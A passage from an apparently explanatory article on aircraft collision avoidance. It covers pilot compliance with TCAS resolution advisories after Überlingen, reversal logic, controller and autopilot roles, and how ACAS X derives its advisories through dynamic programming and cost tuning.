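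In its rule, ICAO accepts the remaining risk. Controllers may describe the other traffic to a crew who are following an RA, but may not direct them around it. The safety flash that FlightGlobal reported on advised pilots to follow the RA even if this information seemed to conflict with it. That advice will occasionally be wrong, but a controller who gives a contrary order is more likely to be unaware of the RA than to know of a hidden aircraft, and the crew cannot tell which is the case.

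### Terrain, stalls and the limits of the aircraft

The warnings that take priority over TCAS concern dangers that TCAS cannot weigh against the risk of a collision. If a ground proximity alert requires a climb during a "Descend" RA, a pilot who follows the RA could hit a mountain. Climbing steeply with too little speed could stall the aircraft. In these cases the crew do have better information than TCAS, from another device designed to detect that danger.

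TCAS prevents some of these conflicts by withholding advice near the ground. According to the Tupolev's manual, the device would not advise a faster descent below a height of 1,450 feet. The manual also gave ground proximity warnings precedence over TCAS, but it did not clearly rank TCAS against the controller.

An aircraft near its maximum altitude may be unable to climb as fast as an RA requires. The safety flash advised pilots in this case to "climb at least a little" and not to descend. Even a slow climb adds some vertical distance, whereas a descent reduces the distance that the other crew is trying to create.

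### The commander's final responsibility

Ladkin's remaining objection is to the principle of compelling a commander to follow a device. Aviation law has traditionally made the commander responsible for the aircraft's safety, and he considered such compulsion unprecedented. The UK's aviation authority had written that pilots "should" rather than "shall" follow an RA, to allow for the few cases in which obeying would make matters worse.

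ICAO's 2003 wording uses "shall" but still lets commanders refuse an RA that would endanger the aeroplane. They may no longer refuse one because they prefer the controller's solution. ICAO also dropped the exception for pilots who can see the other aircraft, which had appeared in the FAA's circular, the German guidance and the Boeing operator's manual. Überlingen supports that change, since the Tupolev's crew had been watching the right aircraft for almost a minute and still could not tell that they were about to hit it.

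The encounter over Yaizu is the best evidence for leaving the commander some freedom. The DC-10's pilot followed his RA to descend until he could see that the 747 was descending too, and then pulled up. Both pilots had then manoeuvred against their RAs, but in opposite directions, which saved 677 people. They had daylight, a clear view of each other and a version of TCAS that could not correct its own advice. ICAO's exception for the safety of the aeroplane would presumably cover what the DC-10's pilot did, but its separate ban on manoeuvring in the opposite sense to an RA has no exception.

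## When a crew does not follow the advisory

Since November 2003, ICAO has required crews to follow an RA even when it conflicts with the controller's instruction, but crews still often respond late, too weakly or not at all. A crew that follows its own RA therefore cannot count on the other crew to do the same.

### How often crews comply

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) compares estimates of how many RAs crews fail to follow, which range from 1% to 35%. The low figures came from the airlines' association IATA, which searched databases for key words without analysing the individual events. The high figure came from data collected in 2011 on en-route flights. Crews flew the wrong vertical speed in 21% of the RAs in that data, did not react in 11%, and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 3%.

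EUROCONTROL also surveyed pilots, and 3,800 responded. Of the 1,321 who had experienced an RA in the previous five years and answered the follow-up questions, 194 recalled at least one that they could not follow or did not follow precisely. EUROCONTROL extrapolated from the answers that crews do not follow about 11% of RAs. That estimate may well be too low, since it depends on pilots remembering and admitting a breach of the rules.

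Radar data avoid this problem. While an RA is in force, the aircraft's transponder can report it to ground stations. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of these reports from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours, and examined 1,176 initial RAs that lasted at least eight seconds. None of the reports collected showed an RA against more than one aircraft, so the three-aircraft conflicts that worried Ladkin must be very rare.

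The study scored the crews' responses in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the vertical speed the RA requires, regardless of what the aircraft was doing beforehand. Method B compares the actual vertical speed with what the aircraft would have reached by then if the pilot had responded in the standard way.

The choice of method matters most for "Level off". If an airliner is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when the RA sounds, a crew who respond exactly as the standard assumes will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute eight seconds later. Method B counts this as correct, but Method A can count it as an opposite response because the aircraft is climbing when it should not be.

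| Method and time after the RA | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 8 seconds | 38% | 24% | Not separated | 34% | 5% |
| A, 12 seconds | 55% | 17% | Not separated | 17% | 11% |
| B, 8 seconds | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |
| B, 12 seconds | 54% | 28% | 6% | 1% | 11% |

An early article on the study, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, reported that crews responded to about 40% of "Level off" RAs by increasing their vertical speed instead of reducing it, but the later edition does not support this. Most of the supposedly opposite responses that the researchers investigated were late responses by crews who had been climbing or descending fast. Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common belief that pilots often delay levelling off until they reach the level the controller assigned, which would mean these crews put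 their clearance ahead of the RA.

The results for "Climb" and "Descend" RAs are harder to dismiss. Even by Method B, crews were fully following only 85 of 270 such RAs after eight seconds. Of the 38 aircraft that had been in level flight, two were following the RA and 24 showed no response. Radar delays are a poor explanation, because the reports reach the ground up to four seconds late, which gives crews extra time, although the radar's estimate of vertical speed also lags. US radar data showed somewhat higher compliance, at 41% for climb RAs and 59% for descend RAs.

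A weak response can still be enough if the aircraft were never going to collide. To see whether compliance made a difference, the researchers examined encounters in which aircraft passed within 1,000 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally. By Method A, crews who followed a "Descend" RA cleared the other aircraft by an average of 407 feet vertically, compared with 295 feet for those who responded too weakly and 60 feet for those who did the opposite. The pattern for "Climb" was similar. The "Descend" figures show the danger of not complying, but they are only a rough measure of it because they come from 18 encounters, two of them with opposite responses.

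Airline crews fully followed 59% of RAs by Method B, compared with 40% for business jet crews. Some crews could not have received an RA. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, 0.6% spent at least five minutes above 10,000 feet with TCAS set to give only TAs, and on another 1.4% it was not working. TCAS units on other aircraft treat an aircraft in TA-only mode as if it had no TCAS.

### Why crews depart from RAs

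In EUROCONTROL's survey, 131 pilots gave a reason for not following an RA. The most common reason, given by 59 of them, was that they could see the other aircraft. Twenty said the RA ended before they could respond, and 14 were too close to the ground. Only five had followed a contrary instruction from a controller. EUROCONTROL accepts that pilots may have had a legitimate reason in about 38% of the cases, mostly because the RA was too brief or the ground too near.

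Nearly half of the RAs that pilots did not follow occurred below 3,000 feet, compared with 13.5% of those they followed. Pilots at low altitude are more likely to see the other aircraft, but this cannot fully explain why crews do not follow RAs. In the radar study, by Method A, crews fully followed only four of 28 climb RAs above 29,000 feet.

Pilots can misjudge what they see, even in daylight. EUROCONTROL describes a case in which the crew of an Avro RJ100 airliner received a "Climb" RA against an ultralight on their approach path. The pilot saw the ultralight, judged that it was already higher, and descended to pass underneath. The ultralight was actually 200 feet below the airliner. The two aircraft passed about 130 metres apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

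In another case, a Boeing 777 crew ignored a "Descend" RA because the conflicting aircraft was below them and the captain thought descending would bring them closer. The other aircraft was climbing fast, and TCAS had calculated that the 777 should pass beneath it. The crew levelled off instead, and the aircraft passed 100 to 200 feet apart vertically. Any altitude-crossing RA will alarm a pilot who looks only at the aircraft's present positions.

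Contrary instructions from controllers are a rarer reason but can be more dangerous, because they may lead a crew to manoeuvre against the RA instead of doing too little. In an example from EUROCONTROL, TCAS advised the crew of an Airbus A319 to keep descending and the crew of a Raytheon 390 business jet to climb, and both complied. Nine seconds after the jet's RA, a controller ordered its crew to descend. They obeyed him for the next 23 seconds, although the RA was still in force, and read back his instructions twice without mentioning the RA. The controller worked out what must be happening and told them to "follow TCAS". Six seconds later the aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

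### Reversing the advice

If a crew descend against a "Climb" RA, the other crew should stop descending and climb. TCAS can achieve this by reversing the sense of both RAs. Version 6.04a could not do so when both aircraft had TCAS. Version 7.0, which both aircraft carried at Überlingen, could, but with restrictions that made it unreliable in just this situation:

- Only the unit with the lower Mode S address could start a reversal. The other could only change its own RA to match.
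- When a unit considered a reversal, it assumed that its own crew were following their RA.
- The units did not reverse their RAs while two aircraft converging in altitude stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically.

At Überlingen the aircraft stayed at nearly the same height as both descended, so the 100-foot limit prevented a reversal whichever unit had the lower address. If the Tupolev's unit had it, that unit was also predicting separation as if its crew were climbing, when they were descending.

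According to *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004), written for EUROCONTROL, engineers identified the problem early in 2000, more than two years before the collision, in simulations of a pilot who follows a late controller's instruction against an RA. That year they drafted a correction, change proposal CP 112, to make a reversal easier once a unit detected that a crew were manoeuvring against their RA. Incidents of this kind then occurred over Belgium in July 2001, France in November 2001 and Germany in February 2002, but CP 112 was still only a proposal when the aircraft collided in July 2002.

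According to the BFU, EUROCONTROL found that TCAS with CP 112 would have issued a reversal, and that the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had followed it. Chabert concludes more cautiously that the change "could have" helped by making a reversal possible.

An estimate from mid-2002 put the rate of this problem in European airspace at 4.7 per million flight hours, or about one late reversal in 213,000 flight hours for one aircraft. The rate covers cases in which an aircraft subject to Europe's first TCAS requirement would receive a late reversal while the other aircraft was manoeuvring against its own RA. It does not include other disobeyed RAs, and it is not a rate of collisions or near misses.

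CP 112 could help in only about half of these cases, because only the aircraft with the lower address could start a reversal, whichever crew was disobeying. It also didn't help when only one aircraft had a working TCAS. Chabert's project developed an improved version, CP 112E, which can bypass the address rule when the predicted vertical gap indicates a collision.

Chabert tested it in simulations using two sets of modelled encounters, one from ICAO's safety standard and one based on European airspace. The table gives the risk ratios.

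| | ICAO model, version 7.0 | ICAO model, with CP 112E | European model, version 7.0 | European model, with CP 112E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews follow their RAs | 1.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| One of the two crews does not | 11.0% | 7.0% | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 9.9% | 9.3% | 12.7% | 12.5% |

In the European model, a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is about eight times as likely when one crew does not follow its advisory, and better reversal logic removes only a small part of the added risk. With version 7.0, meeting an aircraft whose crew ignore TCAS is more dangerous than meeting an aircraft without TCAS. This is probably because coordination commits the crew that follows its advisory to a direction chosen on the assumption that the other crew will go the opposite way.

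### Version 7.1

Version 7.1 of TCAS improved its reversal logic. When one crew manoeuvres against its RA, TCAS can now reverse the other crew's RA and change the first crew's RA to match what that crew is already doing, for example to "Maintain vertical speed, maintain". Pilots must still follow their RAs.

The new logic reverses an RA only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first one and at least four remain before closest approach. The ten-second wait matters because many crews are slow to respond. If TCAS reversed the RAs just as a slow crew began to obey, both aircraft could end up moving in the same vertical direction. Version 7.0 had reversed some RAs that both crews were following correctly, and this reduced the separation between their aircraft. The new logic also makes such reversals less likely.

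At Überlingen these limits would have allowed a reversal between 21:35:06 and 21:35:28. At 21:35:13 the Boeing had descended to about flight level 356. If its crew had then received "Climb, climb NOW" and responded promptly, they would have passed roughly 900 feet above the Tupolev, provided the Tupolev kept descending. A reversal four seconds before the collision would have been almost useless, because the crew need about two and a half seconds to begin responding.

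A crew must also obey a reversal quickly, just after being told to do the opposite. In the European radar data, Michalski and Drozdowski found only five reversals among 169 second RAs. By Method A, crews followed two correctly, overshot one, responded too weakly to one and did the opposite in the last. When EUROCONTROL's survey asked pilots which RAs they practised in training, none mentioned reversals.

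The other main change in version 7.1 was the "Level off" RA, which replaced the confusing "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". The old RA had made up as many as two-thirds of all RAs. Even pilots who followed it and reduced their vertical speed sometimes flew through their assigned level, often triggering an RA in another aircraft above or below.

European rules required version 7.1 in new aircraft from 1 March 2012 and in existing ones from 1 December 2015.

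### Showing RAs to controllers

The transponder reports used in the radar study can also alert controllers to an RA before the crew have time to speak, which is called RA downlink. EUROCONTROL uses the reports for monitoring, and some European control centres display them to controllers. Under ICAO's rule, however, a controller who has seen an RA on the screen formally remains responsible for separation until the pilot reports it. The display still helps the controller avoid giving a contrary instruction and plan for other traffic nearby.

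An incident near Geneva shows how badly a controller can misread an encounter without this information. On 28 February 2005, a Boeing 747 flying to Milan as AZA 9117 was at flight level 320, and a Boeing 757, flight CFG444, was crossing 1,000 feet above. According to the Swiss Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Final Report No. 1974*, a controller cleared the 747 to descend, but it began to climb, probably because of faulty altitude data. The climb triggered a TA. The commander had left the cockpit, and the copilot reacted to the TA by continuing to climb, although a TA calls for no manoeuvre.

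At flight level 324 the 747 had become a threat to the 757. TCAS advised the 757's crew to climb and the 747's crew to descend. The aircraft were on different frequencies, and the two controllers independently gave the same instructions as TCAS. The instructions matched partly because one aircraft was clearly above the other, which made the sensible directions obvious, whereas at Überlingen both aircraft were at the same level. The 747 descended, and the aircraft passed half a nautical mile apart horizontally and 1,700 feet apart vertically.

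Almost a minute later, the 747's controller told its crew, "I don't understand why the TCAS told you to climb", although it had not. The commander remembered seeing a "Descend" RA when he returned to his seat, and a simulation of the encounter produced the same advisory. But the pilot on the radio replied that there had apparently been traffic below, and then suggested that the device might be faulty. The other controller similarly told the 757's crew that the 747 had climbed because of an alert about non-existent traffic.

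The investigators found that the RAs were correct and used EUROCONTROL's downlink records to rule out a false "Climb" RA. Showing the same data on the controller's screen could have corrected the misunderstanding at once, but it would not have given early warning of the climb, because the climb began before either crew had an RA.

Timing would have limited the benefit at Überlingen too. The controller had already given his first order when the RAs sounded, and judging by the later radar images, his next radar update came at 21:35:00. If it had included the RAs, he would have had about three seconds to notice and understand them before he repeated the order, which might have been enough to stop him. The business jet that met the A319 is a more promising case, because the contrary order came nine seconds after the RA.

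The messages also need filtering. Michalski and Drozdowski discarded reports that were corrupted, inconsistent or present in only one radar update. A control centre that waits for a second update before displaying an RA avoids some false alarms but adds about four seconds to the delay. The compliance figures support Johnson's warning that a controller cannot tell from an RA alone whether the crew are following it.

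### Letting the autopilot fly the RA

Under the usual procedure, set out in IATA guidance, the pilot disengages the autopilot and flies the RA by hand. Airbus offers an alternative function that lets an engaged autopilot fly the RA. If the autopilot is off, the flight director displays steering guidance for the pilot to follow. According to EUROCONTROL, in 2017 this function was available for all Airbus aircraft except the A340.

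For a "Climb" or "Descend" RA, the autopilot aims for 200 feet per minute more than the required vertical speed, so that the crew can more easily check that it is responding. For a "Level off" RA, it aims for zero vertical speed. It starts without delay, and in tests its response was equivalent to that of a pilot who reacts within three to five seconds. When the RA ends, it guides the aircraft back to the selected altitude. In its 2017 study, EUROCONTROL identified this autopilot function as the only available safeguard that could limit the consequences when a crew does not follow an RA correctly.

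A second Airbus function reduces the number of RAs. If a TA occurs while the aircraft is approaching its selected altitude, the autopilot slows the climb or descent, so TCAS is less likely to treat a normal level-off as a conflict. Airbus presents both functions as a response to EUROCONTROL's finding that crews fly more than 40% of RAs incorrectly.

The case for automatic responses rests mainly on how they work rather than on measured results in service. Michalski and Drozdowski found no clear difference in compliance between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but they did not compare aircraft with and without automatic responses, so their finding is weak evidence about the effect of automation. Automatic responses should help most when pilots would otherwise respond slowly or weakly, which is far more common than manoeuvring opposite to the advisory.

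Having the autopilot fly the RA also has limits. In EUROCONTROL's survey, the autopilot alone had been flying in only 59% of cases in which the crew did not follow the RA. In the others, the pilots were flying at least partly by hand and would have had to follow the flight director themselves. An autopilot will also carry out a mistaken RA as promptly as a correct one, so the crew still have to watch for stall and terrain warnings. A crew determined to follow the controller's instructions instead can also disconnect the autopilot.

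## How ACAS X computes its advisories

ACAS X gives airline crews the same kinds of advisories as TCAS II, but it relies on computer calculations, rather than hand-written rules, to decide when to issue them. Engineers model how aircraft move, how pilots respond and how bad each outcome would be. Before any flight, a computer uses this model to calculate how bad the outcome of each advisory would be, on average, in every situation the model covers.

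### Why the designers gave up hand-written rules

*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes TCAS logic that had been developed by hand over many years, with unevenly tuned parameters and rules "whose justification has been lost". Kuchar had traced a group of near misses to the way TCAS treats the interval between the modified tau and the plain tau. Because the rules affected one another, engineers' attempts to correct this had unexpected effects elsewhere in the logic. Version 7.1 contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

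Needless alerts were another reason. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2012) attributes about 84% of RAs around US airports to normal procedures. The most common case is an aircraft flying 500 feet above or below another whose pilot is navigating by sight. Some of these RAs may have been justified by a pilot's or controller's mistake, and many required little change of path. RAs during parallel approaches are more disruptive, since nearly all require a manoeuvre and may force the crew to abandon a landing.

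Engineers also designed the TCAS rules around the errors typical of transponder surveillance, so they could not easily add other sources, such as position broadcasts. Unmanned aircraft must also avoid aircraft without transponders, so they need cameras, infrared sensors or radar, whose errors are different.

The FAA compared four ways forward:

- Engineers could keep modifying the TCAS rules, which had proved themselves in service but were hard to change safely.
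- A simpler system could predict a single path for each aircraft. It would be easy to compute, but sensor errors and manoeuvres could make it alert at the wrong time or keep changing its advice.
- A system could alert when the probability of a collision passed a threshold. This allows for uncertain motion, but ignores the fact that the device can still alert later or change its advisory.
- A computer could optimise the advice against a model and a set of costs.

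The FAA chose optimisation and listed its drawbacks. Nobody had certified such a system before, and engineers would no longer have a step-by-step description of the logic to read and check.

### An encounter as a decision problem

The method treats an encounter as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. An MDP consists of states, actions, costs, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities may depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything relevant about the past.

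Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, began with two aircraft meeting head-on, only one of which has the device. Five variables describe the state:

- the other aircraft's altitude relative to one's own
- one's own vertical speed
- the other aircraft's vertical speed
- the time until the aircraft are closest horizontally
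- the advisory in force, including how long the pilot will take to respond to it.

The last variable is necessary because two aircraft in identical positions have different futures if one crew heard "Climb" three seconds ago.

Altitude and speed vary continuously, so the designers divided them into steps. They used 21 relative altitudes, 21 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 41 time values and 23 advisory states, for a total of about 8.7 million combinations.

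The actions are the advisories and the choice to issue none, and the computation gives each a cost. This early version could advise a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute, strengthen it to 2,500, reverse it, or end it. Later versions added "Level off" and the rest of the TCAS advisories.

TCAS projects a straight path, whereas the MDP gives each aircraft a random vertical acceleration every second, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. The model therefore allows for sudden manoeuvres but treats them as unlikely. When a crew follow an advisory, the model replaces the random acceleration with the expected response until the aircraft reaches the required vertical speed.

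Finally, each event has a cost:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Strengthening | 0.009 |
| Reversal | 0.01 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.0001 |

The negative cost is a small reward, which makes it worthwhile to end an advisory once the danger has passed. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos admit that they chose the figures "somewhat arbitrarily", but the ratios determine when an alert is worth issuing. If an alert costs a hundredth as much as an NMAC, it is worth issuing when it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point, other things being equal, which means accepting up to 100 alerts to prevent one NMAC.

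### Working backwards from the collision

The computation starts at the moment when the aircraft pass each other, because the costs there are obvious: 1 if they are within 100 feet vertically and 0 otherwise. It then moves back one second at a time. Let *J*ₖ(*s*) be the lowest expected cost that is achievable from state *s* with *k* seconds left. Then

*J*ₖ(*s*) = min over *a* of [*c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *J*ₖ₋₁(*s*′)].

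Here *c*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate cost of action *a*, such as 0.01 for a first alert. *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′ a second later, and the sum runs over all such states. The expression in brackets is the immediate cost plus the average cost of what follows, assuming the best choice at every later second. The best action is the one for which this total is lowest.

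This formula is the Bellman recursion, and repeating it backwards through time is called dynamic programming. The method accounts for every path the modelled aircraft could follow without listing each one. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, there are more such paths than particles in the universe, yet a desktop computer could finish the calculation in about ten minutes, because each step needs only the costs from the step calculated before it.

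### A small example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two aircraft will pass each other in two time steps, and that an NMAC occurs if their height difference is zero when they pass. In each step, the difference grows by 200 feet, shrinks by 200 feet or stays the same, each with a probability of one third. If the difference is zero, a change in either direction makes it 200 feet. An advisory adds another 200 feet per step. The crew obey it at once and keep following it until the aircraft have passed. An NMAC has a penalty of 1 and an alert has a penalty of 0.01.

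With one turn left, the costs are easy to find:

- At 0 feet, waiting leads to an NMAC one time in three. So does alerting, because a random change can cancel the manoeuvre, and the alert costs another 0.01.
- At 200 feet, waiting again leads to an NMAC one time in three, but alerting rules it out and costs only 0.01.
- At 400 feet, the aircraft cannot meet in a single turn, so waiting costs nothing.

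The lowest costs with one turn left are therefore 0.333, 0.010 and 0. The recursion uses them to work out the costs with two turns left. From 200 feet, for instance, waiting leads to 0, 200 or 400 feet with equal probability, so it costs

(0.333 + 0.010 + 0)/3 = 0.114.

An alert costs 0.010 and again rules out an NMAC. The full results are:

| Turns left | Height difference | Cost of waiting | Cost of alerting | Better choice |
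|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 feet | 0.333 | 0.343 | Wait |
| 1 | 200 feet | 0.333 | 0.010 | Alert |
| 1 | 400 feet | 0 | 0.010 | Wait |
| 2 | 0 feet | 0.118 | 0.121 | Wait |
| 2 | 200 feet | 0.114 | 0.010 | Alert |
| 2 | 400 feet | 0.003 | 0.010 | Wait |

At 400 feet with two turns left, waiting is better because an alert on the next turn will still work if the gap shrinks. A device with a probability threshold could alert too soon. The chance of an NMAC from here is one in nine if nobody acts, so a device with a 10% threshold would alert immediately. The cost of waiting in the recursion is only 0.003, because it includes the option to alert later.

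At 200 feet, waiting risks letting the separation drop to zero, and one turn is too short to recover from that. At 0 feet, waiting is slightly better. Both choices leave a one-in-nine risk of an NMAC, but if the device waits and the aircraft drift apart in the first turn, it can advise them to continue in the same direction. If they don't drift apart, it avoids the penalty for an alert that would no longer help.

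This last result depends on how erratically the aircraft fly. If the height difference stays the same half the time and changes in each direction a quarter of the time, waiting at 0 feet has a cost of 0.135 and alerting has a cost of 0.073, so the device should alert at once. The best choice also depends on the cost assigned to an alert. With the original probabilities and an alert cost of 0.2, waiting becomes the better choice at 200 feet with two turns left, because its cost is 0.178.

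### What the full table advises

The optimised table for the head-on model also delays some alerts between aircraft at nearly the same height. If both are level and there is plenty of time, it may be better to wait and see which ends up higher than to commit to a direction and reverse it later. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that this delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS doesn't have one.

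The early table never issued a first alert less than five seconds before a collision, because the modelled pilot always took five seconds to respond and a later alert could not help. Real pilots sometimes respond faster. Once the designers allowed for that in the model, the table advised alerts closer to the collision.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos report the expected costs behind an advisory in one simulated encounter. The other aircraft was approaching head-on and climbing at about 1,100 feet per minute. With 25 seconds left, "Descend" had an expected cost of 0.012, no advisory 0.013 and "Climb" 0.020, so the optimised logic advised a descent. The other aircraft then levelled off, the logic strengthened the advisory, and the two aircraft passed 396 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS alerted 11 seconds earlier, advised a climb, reversed the advisory 10 seconds later,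 and left a gap of 94 feet. One encounter doesn't measure average performance, but this one shows how an early alert can commit a crew to a direction that later turns out to be wrong.

### Before flight and in flight

This is called "long-horizon" planning, and the horizon here is about 40 seconds. The cost of an advisory accounts for everything the model predicts in that time, including possible strengthenings and reversals. A computer on the ground does all this planning in advance. In the air, the device estimates the current state once a second, looks up the cost of each available advisory and selects the one with the lowest cost.

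The table stores a cost for every advisory in each listed state. Real aircraft are almost always somewhere between these states, so the device can estimate an advisory's cost by averaging its costs in the neighbouring states. It could not do this if the table stored only the name of the best advisory, because "Climb" and "Descend" cannot be averaged.

Stored costs also help when the sensors are uncertain. TCAS works mainly from a single best estimate of each quantity. ACAS X represents its estimate as a set of possible states, each with a probability *b*(*s*), and selects the advisory with the lowest average cost:

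Σ *b*(*s*) *J*(*s*, *a*).

In the small example, suppose that with two turns left the device estimates a 60% probability that the height difference is 400 feet and a 40% probability that it is 200 feet. Waiting is best at 400 feet, the more likely value. But the average cost of waiting is 0.6 × 0.003 + 0.4 × 0.114, or about 0.047, against 0.010 for an alert. The device should therefore alert, even though the aircraft are probably far enough apart for it to wait.

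This averaging is approximate because it ignores any uncertainty that would remain after the next second. It works poorly in problems where some actions are useful mainly for the information they provide. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expected it to work well for collision avoidance, since climbing instead of descending does little to improve the sensors' measurements.

The time to closest approach needs similar treatment once aircraft can turn. A second table gives the probability *D*ₖ that two aircraft will come within 500 feet horizontally in *k* seconds, based on their range, relative speed and direction of relative motion. The device combines the two tables:

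*J*(*a*) = Σ *D*ₖ *J*ₖ(*a*).

The sum includes a term for the possibility that the aircraft will not come that close within the horizon. When they will probably pass well to the side of each other, this term makes an alert less favorable, so no separate rule is needed. In one simulated encounter, dividing range by closing speed gave a single estimate of about 22 seconds, while the table gave a 40% probability of no horizontal conflict within 40 seconds and an average time to conflict of 12 seconds if there was one. The split into two tables also saves much memory, but it assumes that a climb or descent does not affect horizontal motion.

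Slow convergence, which causes trouble for tau in TCAS, also required a correction in ACAS X. The computation originally stopped when the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally. Two aircraft on nearly parallel tracks can stay that close for many seconds, during which an advisory could still prevent a collision. The designers therefore extended the computation by five steps at the point of horizontal conflict.

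Some restrictions depend on information available only during the encounter, so the device adds further costs in flight before it compares the advisories. These online costs can rule out a descent near the ground, for example. They also enforce coordination, so if the other aircraft has sent the message "do not pass above", the device assigns a prohibitive cost to every upward advisory.

In principle, one computation could choose advisories for both aircraft together. It would avoid telling both to climb, without needing a separate rule, because two climbs would not move the aircraft further apart. But the state would have to include both crews' responses, and finding the exact optimum is generally infeasible when each aircraft has its own imperfect measurements. The airliner version therefore keeps the TCAS coordination messages, which it needs anyway to work with aircraft that still carry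 TCAS. An aircraft that receives contradictory restrictions from two others may have to level off.

### Pilots who respond late or not at all

The first optimised tables were based on the same assumption as TCAS, that pilots respond on time. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer replaced this assumption with a probability that the pilot responds in each second.

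After a first advisory, a crew that has not yet responded has a 1/6 probability of responding each second. The average delay is still five seconds, but some crews respond at once, and about 16% have not responded after ten chances. After a change of advisory, the probability is 1/4 and the average delay is three seconds.

The researchers tried two assumptions about crews who do not respond to a change in advisory. In the simpler model, these crews stop following any advisory. In the more detailed model, they continue to follow the old one, so a crew told to reverse a descent may keep descending for several seconds. With the more detailed model, the optimised table advises reversals in more situations, to leave time for a slow change of direction.

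The device cannot directly observe whether the crew intend to comply, so it compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed each possible response would produce, and updates the probability of each response using Bayes' rule. Immediately after a first "Descend" advisory, it assigns a probability of 1/6 that the crew are responding. In one simulated encounter, this probability had risen to about 90% ten seconds after a pilot began to follow a strengthened advisory.

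To measure how much the assumption matters, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested each table with crews it was not designed for, in half a million simulated encounters. The table optimised for punctual crews led to about 58 NMACs per million encounters when crews were punctual and 140 when their delays varied. The table optimised for variable crews, using the simpler model, led to 59 and 72 respectively. The second table was therefore about as safe with punctual crews and much safer with realistic, variable ones, but it alerted in 12.9% of encounters instead of 11.5%.

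Neither model includes a crew who deliberately manoeuvre against a first advisory, as the Tupolev's crew did at Überlingen, although Kochenderfer and colleagues cite that collision as evidence that TCAS failed to anticipate the range of pilots' responses. If a crew descend steadily during a "Climb" advisory, the model used by their own aircraft's device does not account for the descent, and Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warn that the device's estimates may then become unstable. The device in the other aircraft can handle the descent better because it models the disobedient aircraft as moving at random. The descent changes its estimate of the state, and therefore the costs of continuing or reversing its advisory. Whether it can then reverse the advisory depends on the coordination rules.

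### Encounters drawn from radar data

Random vertical accelerations are adequate for building a table but too crude for measuring safety. There are also too few recorded near mid-air collisions to measure safety by replaying them. Lincoln Laboratory therefore used nine months of US radar data to build an encounter model, which generates new encounters statistically similar to real traffic.

The model is a network of conditional probabilities. It draws starting values for 16 variables, including the class of airspace, the type of aircraft, the airspeed and the acceleration, so that unlikely combinations come up rarely. A second network then changes the turn rate and vertical speed during the encounter. Engineers simulate millions of these encounters with and without the device to estimate the risk ratio, and use a European model as a further check.

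The test model needs to differ from the one used to compute the table, because otherwise good results would show only that the computer had solved the problem it was given. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos optimised a table for one level of random acceleration and tested it on aircraft that flew more steadily or more erratically. Safety declined when the aircraft were more erratic than the table was designed for, but not abruptly. The table also performed well in encounters from the radar-based model, in which aircraft move quite differently.

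They then tried a more cautious recursion, which calculates each advisory's expected cost under several models of motion and uses the highest. In a set of very dangerous encounters, the ordinary table alerted in 93.2% of cases and the cautious version in 96.3%. The cautious version also cut the probability of an NMAC from 0.000875 to 0.000295, but it can only account for the models that the designers include.

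To assess needless alerts, the engineers replayed the flight paths from more than 100,000 encounters recorded in 21 busy US terminal areas and compared what each system would have advised. Because all of these encounters had triggered TCAS, they are good evidence of which TCAS alerts ACAS X would avoid, but much weaker evidence of whether it would alert in situations where TCAS had not alerted. Separate models of particular procedures, such as parallel approaches, and a set of unusually difficult encounters provide some of the missing evidence.

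### Tuning the costs

A table that minimises its assigned penalties can still be unacceptable to pilots. Holland and colleagues describe nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. In each round a computer produced a new table, engineers compared it with TCAS in simulation, and specialists decided which behaviour to change. They judged safety by the risk ratio, disruption by the number and type of alerts, and acceptability to pilots by features such as reversals and altitude crossings. They also examined hundreds of encounters individually and flew some in a simulator.

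The first table in this series produced nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The arithmetic was correct, but the cost function set the cost of a reversal too low and did not account for how confusing repeated reversals would be to a crew.

The engineers raised the cost of a reversal and gave any further reversal in the same encounter an infinite cost, which rules it out because no benefit can outweigh it. This protects the crew from repeated contradictory advice, but it also prevents a second reversal in the rare encounter where one would help, perhaps because the other aircraft has changed direction twice. TCAS has a similar limit of one reversal based on the geometry of the encounter.

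The early tables also alerted less often than TCAS but issued more climbs and descents, which disrupt traffic more than a "Level off". The engineers raised the general penalty for alerting and added one that grew with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised one. Advisories close to what the crew were already doing therefore carried lower penalties, and over the following rounds "Level off" and "Monitor vertical speed" replaced many climbs and descents.

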